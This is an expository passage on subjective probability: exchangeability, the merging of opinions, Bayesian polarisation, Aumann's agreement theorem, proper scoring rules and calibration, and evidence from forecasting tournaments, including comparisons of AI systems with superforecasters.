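In 1931 de Finetti replaced the idea of an unknown chance with a judgement about order. A person treats a series of outcomes as *exchangeable* if they would assign it the same probability in any order. For someone who treats three throws of a die as exchangeable, a single six is as probable on the first throw as on the second or the third.

Anna's credences are like this. Her probability for a six followed by some other number is

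1/2 × (1/2 × 1/2) + 1/2 × (1/6 × 5/6) = 7/36,

and she gives the same probability to another number followed by a six. But she doesn't treat the throws as independent. Her probability for a six on the first throw is 1/3, and if she gets one, her probability for a second six rises to 5/12.

De Finetti proved a theorem about anyone who treats yes-or-no outcomes as exchangeable, however long the series. Their probability for any particular series with k successes in n trials must have the form

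P = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ).

The expression θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of the series if every trial independently had the same chance θ of success. F is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and the integral averages the expression over F. Anna's F puts half its weight on θ = 1/2 and half on θ = 1/6, which gives the sum above. In Scientific American, Spiegelhalter calls the result remarkable because it means someone who starts from a purely subjective judgement should act as if objective chances produced the outcomes.

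The theorem applies only if the series could go on indefinitely. Suppose a bag holds one red ball and one white ball, and someone draws both, one after the other. Red then white is as probable as white then red, so the order makes no difference. But no mixture of fixed chances fits this case, since any chance between 0 and 1 would allow two reds.

Subjectivists take the theorem as support for their view because it starts from credences about outcomes that people can observe, and F follows from those credences. When physicists say that they are estimating an unknown chance of decay, de Finetti can reply that they are revising their credences about further decays. As Sumpter explains, de Finetti concluded that there was no need to posit an objective probability behind these credences.

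Objectivists derive the equation from chances instead. If a die has a fixed but unknown chance of landing six, the Principal Principle requires credences of this form, with F as the person's credence about the chance. The fixed chance also explains why the order of the results makes no difference, whereas de Finetti has to treat exchangeability as an opinion that someone happens to hold. The mathematics is consistent with both interpretations, since it shows that people can learn from frequencies without believing in chances but leaves open whether chances exist.

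A judgement of exchangeability can also be wrong. In the experiment with 350,757 coin tosses, coins landed on their starting side more often in people's early tosses than in their later ones, so anyone who expected this effect should not have treated the tosses as exchangeable. The same applies to rainy days, which tend to come in spells, so three wet days in a row are more probable than three scattered ones.

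### Three opinions about a drawing pin

Grace, Henry and Iris want to know how often a drawing pin lands point up, and they treat its landings as exchangeable. Statisticians often use a *Beta distribution* for F. It has two parameters, a and b, which act roughly like a earlier successes and b earlier failures. After k successes in n trials, the distribution Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the probability of success on the next trial is its mean:

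(a + k)/(a + b + n).

Grace starts with Beta(1, 1), which spreads probability evenly over every possible θ. Henry expects the pin to behave much like a coin and starts with Beta(20, 20). Iris thinks it will rarely land point up and starts with Beta(2, 8).

| | Prior | Before any landings | After 7 point up in 10 | After 700 point up in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
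| Henry | Beta(20, 20) | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.692 |
| Iris | Beta(2, 8) | 0.200 | 0.450 | 0.695 |

Grace and Henry started with the same probability but differed after ten landings, because Henry's prior counts for as much as 40 landings and Grace's for only two. They are in effect using Carnap's formula with λ equal to 2 for Grace and 40 for Henry. Logic couldn't determine λ, but after 1,000 landings its value makes little difference, and all three people's probabilities are within one percentage point of each other.

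Noah, however, is certain that θ is exactly 1/2. Since his F has no weight anywhere else, he will still give a probability of 1/2 after 700 successes in 1,000 trials, or 7 million in 10 million.

### The merging theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result in 1962, which does not require exchangeability. Let P and Q be the credences of two people who see the same results x₁, x₂ and so on. Suppose that Q gives a probability of 0 to everything to which P gives 0. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the largest difference

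|P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|

over all statements A about the series shrinks towards 0 as n grows. If P also gives 0 to everything to which Q gives 0, then both people are certain that their opinions will merge. In other words, they may disagree about how probable things are as long as they agree about what has any probability at all.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by comparing the probabilities that the two people gave to the results so far. As long as one of them keeps predicting better than the other, the ratio of these probabilities keeps changing. The condition about zeros ensures that, according to Q, the ratio settles at a positive number. After that, neither person predicts noticeably better, because their predictions are almost the same.

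Grace, Henry and Iris meet the condition, but Grace and Noah don't. Noah is certain that the share of landings with the point up will tend to exactly 1/2. Grace gives this a probability of 0, as she does every other exact value. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary for merging, as well as sufficient.

Many subjectivists have relied on results like this to explain how science can be objective if probabilities are personal. *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism* (Bandyopadhyay and Brittan, 2010) describes the typical view as coherence plus the expectation that rational people's beliefs will converge. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) quotes three psychologists and statisticians who wrote in 1963 that merging is one reason people call empirical research "objective". Caticha needs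 a similar result to support his claim that evidence keeps shrinking the subjective part of a probability.

### No guaranteed speed

The theorem doesn't guarantee that opinions will converge by any particular time. In one of QuantEcon's simulations, a sceptic with the prior Beta(1, 8) and an optimist with Beta(8, 1) watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. They start with credences of 0.11 and 0.89 that the first toss will be heads. After 600 tosses, their credences differ by only about one percentage point on whether the next toss will be heads, but by 23 points on whether the long-run frequency of heads is above a certain value near 0.64.

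Opinions merge more slowly for other coins. QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins with chances of heads drawn from the sceptic's prior. The largest difference between the two people averaged 49 points after 500 tosses and 30 points after 2,000. The two opinions merged most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, a rate the optimist had considered almost impossible.

Two people who still disagree after a million observations can therefore always say that it is too early to expect agreement. For questions such as who will win an election, far fewer observations are available.

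### When the prior swamps the data

For a coin or an ordinary die, the posterior closes in on the true frequencies as long as the prior doesn't exclude them, as *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) explains. But this can fail if the number of possible outcomes is infinite, as with a die that has a face for every whole number. Freedman showed in 1963 that for any true hypothesis about such a die and any false one, there is a prior that doesn't exclude the true hypothesis but still makes its holder ever more certain of the false one.

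Bayesians replied that nobody would use such a contrived prior, so Diaconis and Freedman looked at priors that practising statisticians had suggested. In one example, someone measures a quantity with an instrument whose errors follow an unknown but symmetrical pattern, and the prior allows for a huge variety of patterns. If the real pattern has three peaks of a certain shape, the Bayesian estimate never stops swinging between two wrong values, one on each side of the truth, although the simple average of the readings would converge on the right answer. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in models with very many unknowns, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

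For the infinite die, statisticians know of priors that always converge, and small changes to a bad prior can make it much better. Diaconis and Freedman also recommend testing a prior on invented data before using it, and changing it if the resulting posterior looks unreasonable. This makes failure less likely, but someone has to judge what is unreasonable.

### Being certain of success

Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the two people are certain their opinions will merge, and they could be wrong. Nielsen and Stewart report that the philosopher John Earman complained in 1992 that the phrase "almost surely", which mathematicians use for events of probability 1, "sometimes serves as a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept". For example, any particular endless sequence of heads and tails has probability 0, but one such sequence will occur if a coin is tossed forever.

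Earman also considered the idea that agreeing on what has zero probability is part of what makes a group a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart object that this would make scientists agree on zero probabilities by definition, when the question is whether real scientists do.

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that certainty of success is a fault in itself ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose Clara watches an endless series of 0s and 1s and wants to know whether it is periodic, meaning that it consists of one block repeated for ever. She is open-minded, in that no finite number of digits could settle her opinion for good. An opponent can repeat a block until she thinks the series is probably periodic, then break the pattern until she thinks it probably isn't. The opponent can then repeat the whole series so far until she changes her mind again, and so on without end.

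Belot proves that Clara would fail in this way on almost all series, in a sense of "almost all" that mathematicians use to compare infinite sets. Yet coherence requires her to give probability 0 to seeing any such series, so she can't allow even a small chance that she will never find the answer.

How serious this is depends on how one measures "almost all". Suppose Clara gives half her credence to the hypothesis that a fair coin produced the digits, and spreads the other half over all the periodic series. The probability that a fair coin produces a series that defeats her is then 0. Belot's argument is more worrying if a clever opponent chooses the digits than if a coin produces them.

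Convergence also depends on the rule that Kolmogorov added for infinite series of events. *Bayesian Humility* (Elga 2016) points out that Bayesians who reject this rule are free to doubt that they will reach the truth. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) replies that the modest credences people have proposed for this purpose can converge to certainty about something false. According to *Pride and Probability*, convergence is typical for several classes of questions, but every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it isn't.

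### The same evidence can drive people apart

Anna and Ben moved further apart after their first six, but both became more confident that the die was loaded. The same evidence can also move two people in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart give an example of two polling experts, here called Leo and Mia, before an election. A and B are competing for the opposition's nomination, and C and D for the government's. Leo and Mia then learn that A and C have won.

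| | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins | The opposition wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, before | 17% | 25% | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Leo, after | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Mia, before | 50% | 8% | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| Mia, after | 67% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The gap between them grows from 17 to 33 percentage points, even though both have followed Bayes' rule. Leo thinks the opposition has chosen its weaker candidate, while Mia thinks it has chosen its stronger one. In general, evidence pushes two people further apart if the more doubtful person thinks the evidence is less probable when the claim is true than when it is false, and the more confident person thinks the opposite.

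In a well-known 1979 experiment, people with opposing views on whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies, and both sides became more confident. Nielsen and Stewart argue that such behaviour doesn't prove anyone was irrational. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows that people who disagree about how biased a source is can stay divided even when public information is plentiful. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) finds that public information can drive rational people towards opposite extremes on every issue at once.

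These models show that polarisation *can* be rational, not that it usually is. Dorst, who thinks polarisation may well be rational, gives one reason in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* to think the standard models miss part of it. A Bayesian's current credence must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how probable they think each one is. If Mia expected next month's news to make her more confident, she would have to be more confident already. But people who know what company they will keep can often predict which way their political opinions will move.

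Endless evidence doesn't rule out polarisation either. Nielsen and Stewart prove that one can always split a person's credences P into two parts,

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ,

where Pᵃ meets the merging theorem's condition with respect to another person's credences Q, and Pˢ is certain of something to which Q gives a probability of 0. If the second person can take in any evidence that the first can, and the evidence eventually settles every question, then the first person must give a probability of δ to merging with the second. They must give the remaining 1 − δ to polarising completely, which means that the largest difference between them approaches 1. Nothing in between has any probability.

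Suppose Noah becomes less dogmatic about the drawing pin. He now gives 10% of his credence to θ being exactly 1/2 and spreads the other 90% evenly, as Grace does with all of hers. For Noah, δ is 0.9, so he must give a 10% probability to polarising with Grace. They will polarise if θ is 1/2, because he will become almost certain of that value while Grace's probability for it stays at 0. Even then, both will give each outcome of the next toss a probability close to 1/2. Complete polarisation in this technical sense may therefore concern one narrow question and have no effect on practical predictions.

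### Truth or only consensus

With the third die, Anna and Ben both became almost certain of the same falsehood, because neither had considered the right hypothesis. The merging theorem covers only how one person's credences compare with another's, not how either person's compare with a true value. Sumpter says the observers settle on the value that "the model and the data pick out together".

Someone who believes in real chances can also apply the theorem by letting Q stand for those chances instead of a second person's credences. If P gives positive probability to those exact chances being the right ones, P's predictions will merge with them. QuantEcon notes that this fails for smooth priors such as those of Grace, Henry and Iris, because they give every exact value a probability of 0. Their predictions for the next landing still approach the pin's true frequency, so the failure matters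 only for statements about the endless series. De Finetti would reject this use of the theorem, since he thought there were no real chances for Q to represent.

Diaconis and Freedman proved that, under certain conditions, a prior converges on the true value, whatever that value is, if and only if everyone with a different prior is sure that their predictions will merge with predictions based on that prior. A subjectivist who cares about convergence to the truth can therefore describe it as consensus, without referring to chances.

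This requires agreement from every possible prior within the model, which is far more than agreement between two particular people, and it still assumes that the model is right. Agreement between Grace and Iris is better evidence about the pin than agreement between two people who both started with Grace's prior, because Grace and Iris had different expectations and the landings outweighed them. Their agreement is no evidence against an assumption they share, such as that the pin doesn't bend as they throw it.

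### Aumann's agreement theorem

The merging theorem concerns people with different priors who see the same data. QuantEcon contrasts it with a 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann about people with the same prior who have different private information. Suppose two such people update correctly and their current credences in some event are *common knowledge*, meaning that both know the two credences, both know that both know them, and so on. Aumann proved that the credences must be equal.

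A raffle with nine tickets shows how people can reach this point. Grace and Henry both consider every ticket equally likely to win, and they want to know the probability that the winning number is 3 or 4. Grace learns whether the number is in the range 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Henry learns whether it is in the range 1–4, in the range 5–8, or exactly 9. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The winning number is 1.

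1. Grace knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3.
2. Henry knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says 1/2.
3. Grace says 1/3 again. If the number had been 4, Henry's answer would have allowed her to work that out, and she would have said 1.
4. Henry can now rule out 4, so he also says 1/3.

People can agree without having made full use of what they know. Suppose that Grace and Henry each see how a different fair coin landed, and the question is whether the two coins match. Each gives a probability of 1/2, and hearing the other say 1/2 teaches them nothing. They agree at once, but they have shared only their credences. If they told each other what they had seen, they could be certain of the answer.

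The theorem depends on the common prior. Anna and Ben can know each other's credences about the die, and know that they know them, and still disagree, because they started at 1/2 and 1/10. Part of that difference comes from information Ben could share, since he knows the friend who handed over the die. If they still disagreed after sharing everything, they would have different priors and the theorem would not apply. Forecasters in tournaments often still disagree after exchanging their reasons, and errors in updating could explain this as well as different priors could.

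### Gillies's argument from a shared purse

Gillies, who included intersubjective probabilities among his four grades, extended the Dutch book argument from one person to a group. Suppose Anna and Ben are business partners who share their money, and each will bet at prices that match their own credences. Anna pays Eve 50p for a bet that pays £1 if the die is loaded. Eve then buys the same bet from Ben for 10p.

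| The die is | Anna | Ben | The partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded | +50p | −90p | −40p |
| Fair | −50p | +10p | −40p |

Anna and Ben are each coherent, but together they lose 40p whatever happens. Eve's profit is the difference between their prices, so the partners can avoid a certain loss only by betting at the same odds. Gillies concluded that a group with a common interest has a reason to form a shared probability, and that its members need to exchange information to do so.

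If Anna and Ben kept separate purses, one would win and the other would lose, and only Eve would be sure of her result in advance. Even if they shared a purse, they could protect themselves without agreeing by letting only one of them place bets. The argument also doesn't favour any particular number. They would be equally safe from Eve if both used 30%, or if both used 99% because Anna had chosen it by tossing a coin. The exchange of information that Gillies requires, rather than the threat of losing money, makes a group's probability more than a convention.

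D'Agostini (1999), in *Teaching statistics in the physics curriculum*, writes that rational people who share the same information recover the ideal of objectivity "through intersubjectivity". Grace, Henry and Iris did so after 1,000 landings. They began with different priors, and the shared evidence gave them an intersubjective probability, although they had to agree beforehand that the landings were exchangeable and that any frequency was possible. After only ten landings they also had the same information, but their probabilities still ranged from 0.450 to 0.667. Aumann's theorem assumes more at the start, because a common prior is already an intersubjective probability, and talking only extends it to what each person has learned in private.

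People estimating the election's outcome may have neither enough shared evidence nor a common prior. The opposition's campaign team shares a budget, so its members have a reason to agree on one probability of winning before they decide how to spend it. If they all settled on 80%, Eve could not profit from differences between their probabilities, even if they had misread the polls.

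## Measuring which probabilities were better once the outcome is known

One election result is only weak evidence about whether the campaign team's 80% was a good forecast, so judging the method that produced the number is more informative. Ramsey suggested this in the 1926 essay where he discussed betting and coherence. His example was a person who, on seeing a yellow toadstool, always believes to some degree that it is unwholesome. Ramsey wrote that the best degree of belief for this person is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. If 30 in 100 are, the person should have a credence of 0.3 each time.

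Ramsey thought we can praise or blame a single opinion only for being true or false. But we can judge a habit by comparing the degree of belief it produces with how often it leads to the truth, and then judge each opinion by the habit behind it. If about 30% of yellow toadstools are unwholesome, for example, believing to degree 0.3 that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is a better habit than believing it to degree 0.9. This standard doesn't require an individual toadstool to have a chance of being unwholesome, because it uses only the proportion that are.

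Ramsey's standard applies to whatever way a person sorts toadstools. Suppose half of the yellow ones have a ring on the stem, and 60% of those are unwholesome, while none of the yellow ones without a ring are. Someone who checks the stem and has credences of 0.6 and 0 that the toadstools are unwholesome meets the standard, but so does someone who ignores the stem and always has a credence of 0.3. Only the first person can tell which half of the yellow toadstools is safe to eat.

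### Calibration and resolution

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. This is Ramsey's standard applied to a record of forecasts.

Suppose it rains on four days out of ten. Ruth gives a 40% probability of rain every day. Sam gives 80% on five of the days, four of which are wet, and 0% on the other five, which are all dry. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Sam's forecasts are far more useful. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, reflects this. Ruth's score is

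(4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²)/10 = 0.24,

and Sam's is

(4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² + 5 × 0²)/10 = 0.08.

Lower scores are better. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950, and in 1973 Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

Here N is the number of forecasts, nₖ is the number of times the forecaster gave the probability fₖ, oₖ is how often the event happened on those occasions, and o is how often it happened overall. The first part is the calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The second is *resolution*, which measures how well the forecasts separate the occasions when the event happens from those when it doesn't. The third part depends only on the weather and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for these ten days.

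Tom separates the days just as Sam does but is too cautious, giving 60% where Sam gives 80% and 20% where Sam gives 0%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Sam | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Tom | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Tom is badly calibrated but still scores much better than Ruth. Anyone who knows his record could also correct his forecasts by reading his 60% as 80% and his 20% as 0%. Nobody could improve Ruth's forecasts this way, because she makes the same one every day.

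A forecaster can also manipulate calibration. If it has rained on fewer than 70% of the days when Ruth said 70%, she can raise that share by saying 70% on a few days when she is certain of rain. Her calibration will improve, but her Brier score will be worse than if she had said 100% on those days.

### Why honesty gives the best expected Brier score

Suppose Clara's credence in rain is p, but she reports r. If it rains, her penalty is (1 − r)², and if it doesn't, her penalty is r². By her own estimate, her expected penalty is

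p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on what she reports, and (r − p)² is 0 only if r = p. So she expects the best score only if she reports her real credence, which makes the Brier score *strictly proper*.

Some natural-looking scores are not proper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, consider the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome. For a credence p and a report r, the expected penalty is p + r(1 − 2p). This is linear in r, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless p is exactly 1/2. If Clara's credence is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

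To make scores easier to read, Kučinskas and his co-authors propose a *Brier Index*, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score. Perfect foresight gets 100%, and always saying 50% gets 50%. They argue that the index is strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but a reader pointed out in a comment that this doesn't follow. For a single question, the index is one minus the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so Clara would again do best to report 1. The incentive to exaggerate becomes very small when the index covers many questions.

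People who believe in chance can also use the formula for Clara's expected penalty, taking p to be the chance of rain. The forecaster whose number is closest to p will then have the best score on average, even though nobody can observe p. De Finetti, who used such scores himself, could accept the same mathematics and take p to be a credence.

### When two good scores disagree

The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty ranges from 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, to infinity, for one who was certain and wrong.

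The two scores can rank forecasters differently. Suppose it rains on one day in ten. Una gives a 1% probability of rain every day, and Victor gives 25%.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Una, always 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Victor, always 25% | 0.113 | 0.40 |

Una does better on the Brier score and Victor on the logarithmic score, partly because the two scores give different weights to the decisions people might base on a forecast. Suppose many people are planning outdoor events, and each will hire a tent if the probability of rain is above some threshold. The right probability is 10%, so Una's forecast misleads people with thresholds between 1% and 10%, and Victor's misleads those with thresholds between 10% and 25%. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that a proper score is equivalent to adding up the losses from such decisions, with some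 weight on each threshold. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, whereas the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1.

So people have to judge which errors matter most before they can say whether Una or Victor did better. They can compare Ruth and Sam without making that judgment. Both were calibrated, but Sam's forecasts divided the ten days to which Ruth gave the same probability into two groups with different frequencies of rain. The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg showed in 1983 that in such cases every strictly proper score favours the forecaster who makes the finer division.

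### Scoring a prior

The logarithmic score can also test a prior. A prior assigns a probability to each outcome in a series, given the outcomes before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole series, and the total logarithmic penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability.

Bayesian Spectacles' *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* applies this to an experiment in which nine-year-old Emily Rosa tested 15 practitioners of Therapeutic Touch, who claim to feel a "human energy field" around a patient's body. They put their hands through a screen and guessed which one Emily was holding her own hand above. They were right 70 times in 150, slightly fewer than the 75 expected by chance.

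A sceptic was sure that the success rate was exactly 1/2, a cautious believer expected a rate a little above 1/2, and an optimistic believer expected one around 3/4. The sceptic gave this result about five times the probability that the cautious believer did, and 26 times the probability that the optimist did. The cautious believer therefore predicted the result about five times as well as the optimist, although both priors were personal opinions.

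Gelman and Hennig had written that priors, as subjectivists understand them, cannot be falsified. The example shows that we can at least use data to rank them. But Christian Robert has pointed out that we can learn only so much about a prior from data, because people with different smooth priors usually end up making nearly the same predictions.

### Accuracy as a reason to be coherent

Scores also provide an argument for coherence that doesn't involve betting. If someone's credences break the rules of probability, some coherent set of credences would be more accurate whatever happens. De Finetti proved the basic result, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce turned it into an argument about truth.

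Dan, who lost 10p to Eve whatever the result of a football match, had credences of 0.3 in a home win, 0.3 in an away win and 0.5 in there being a winner. Someone with credences of 0.267, 0.267 and 0.533 would be coherent, because the first two add up to the third. The table shows each person's total squared error over the three credences.

| Result | Dan's total error | Total error of the coherent credences |
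|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.830 | 0.827 |
| Away win | 0.830 | 0.827 |
| Draw | 0.430 | 0.427 |

Dan does slightly worse in every case. To see why, we can treat his three credences as the coordinates of a point in space. Each of the three results is also a point, such as (1, 0, 1) for a home win, which makes the first and third propositions true. Coherent credences fill the triangle between these points, and Dan's point lies just off it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the nearest point on the triangle is closer to all three corners than Dan's point is.

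Under a strictly proper score, coherent people always expect their own credences to have the lowest penalty. So no other credences can have a lower penalty in every outcome, because a coherent person would then expect those credences to do better.

The argument depends on the choice of score. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, and we measure error by the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for the door with the prize, 0 for the others), without squaring it. Someone with a credence of 1/3 for each door has a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 wherever the prize is. Someone with a credence of 0 for every door is incoherent but has a total error of only 1. Joyce needed a reason to reject this measure that didn't assume that coherence is good. He later argued that a good measure shouldn't rule out any coherent credences in advance, because someone might know that the chances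 had exactly those values, and then those credences would be the right ones to have. De Finetti could not have used this defence, because it relies on chances.

The philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised another problem in 2012. Suppose Dan knows that the home and away teams each have a 0.3 chance of winning, and his credences match those chances, but his credence that either team will win is 0.5. He should then keep the first two credences and raise the third to 0.6. But if the match is a draw, this change increases his total squared error from 0.43 to 0.54. To adopt credences that are more accurate than his original ones in every outcome, he would have to ignore the chances he knows. So the argument shows that something is wrong with Dan's credences, but not how he should fix them.

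### How well people forecast

Weather forecasters have had the most practice at giving probabilities. The United States began issuing probability forecasts to the public nationwide in 1965. In the 1970s Murphy and Robert Winkler found that the rain forecasts of American government meteorologists were very well calibrated. The forecasters answered much the same question every day and learned the answer soon afterwards.

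Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean that the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses the story to introduce a test of whether numbers would have been better than words. Many intelligence analysts avoid numbers because they think world politics is too complex for the difference between 60% and 70% to mean anything.

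Friedman and his colleagues used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for tournaments run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers forecast, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon before a certain date. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to teams and some to a short training course. At the end of each year, they designated the top 2% as *superforecasters*.

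The researchers analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider category, as if the forecaster had used a vaguer expression, and calculated how much the Brier score changed. Seven categories correspond to a scale of phrases such as "unlikely" and "very likely", three to low, medium and high confidence, and two to saying only which outcome is more likely.

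| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Average increase with 7 equal categories | With 3 | With 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40% | 236% | 562% |

Rounding made every group's scores worse on average, and hurt the best forecasters most. Superforecasters' percentage increases were enormous partly because their original penalties were so small. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to an event that doesn't happen, rounding to the middle of the lowest of seven categories makes it 7%, which increases a tiny penalty about fiftyfold. The median increase across questions for superforecasters was still substantial, at 10% with seven categories and 55% with three.

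Easy questions don't explain the whole result either, because rounding superforecasters' numbers into seven categories made them less accurate in every part of the scale, including near 50%. The average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability. For other forecasters, rounding the most extreme probabilities sometimes helped. It improved the median Brier score for these forecasts by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score by 7.5%, because people who had been almost certain were sometimes wrong.

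So the choice between 60% and 70% can be informative, even about politics, if the forecaster is skilled enough. Friedman and his colleagues didn't test whether the third digit of a forecast means anything, and about three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%. They also rounded the numbers afterward instead of asking people to use words, and the average forecast concerned an event only 76 days away.

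*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that the forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, with slight overconfidence. Sumpter adds that superforecasters had no privileged information and revised their probabilities in many small steps instead of a few large ones.

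### Markets and machines

*The knowability of the future*, a much larger study, examined about a million resolved prediction-market contracts, whose prices can be read as probabilities. The contracts came from four platforms and covered twelve subject areas, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead. The study found that prices were well calibrated overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that it also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. Good overall calibration can therefore hide poor calibration on the questions that matter most.

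A score needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so it can also compare forecasters who reason in different ways. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The superforecasters had forecast different events in 2024, so the comparison required a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

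*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

### Luck and single events

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe a dispute over whether a unique event can have a probability at all. Scoring partly avoids this dispute because a forecaster's record can combine forecasts of a coup, an election and a trade deal, none of which will happen again. But scoring judges the forecaster, as Ramsey judged mental habits, and is little help in judging any one forecast.

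If the opposition wins the election, someone who gave it a 90% probability gets a penalty of 0.01 and someone who gave it 55% gets 0.20. Someone who was certain it would win, for no good reason, gets 0, the best possible score.

Luck matters less as the number of forecasts grows, but it can take a long time to fade. Suppose the two forecasters who gave rain probabilities of 70% and 55% after looking at the same charts disagree in this way on many days, each with a 70% chance of rain. The forecaster who says 55% will still have the better Brier score about 35% of the time after ten days, about 5% of the time after 100, and well under 1% of the time after 300.

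This calculation assumes that the days are independent, but forecasts often aren't, especially when thousands of people answer the same question and a single surprise affects them all. Friedman and his colleagues therefore treated their data as 380 questions rather than 888,328 separate forecasts. They also report that superforecasters generally kept their lead in later years. If they had just been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average.

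Scores from different sets of questions are harder to compare. Someone who forecasts whether it will rain in a desert will have an excellent Brier score without much skill. Researchers usually adjust scores for difficulty, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), but they must first decide how to measure difficulty.

### Questions about the distant future

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested forecasting on questions that can't be scored for decades. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts gave probabilities for threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. They had incentives to give good reasons and to persuade one another.

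*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not change each other's views much after four months of discussion. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The median probability given to human extinction by 2100 was about 6% among experts and about 1% among superforecasters.

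Karger and his colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing hard-to-find clues, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views once the risk of an embarrassing score becomes remote. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other participants were. However, sincere Bayesians with different priors could also keep disagreeing when they share little evidence.

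Waiting until 2100 would tell us little about whether 6% or 1% was the better forecast of human extinction by then. Nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction. If humanity survives, their Brier penalties will be 0.0036 and 0.0001, but survival was likely under either forecast.

Short-term accuracy might help us decide whom to trust about the long term. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy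 considerably.

The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term estimates of risk were all close to zero. The accuracy scores therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either the 6% or the 1% estimate.

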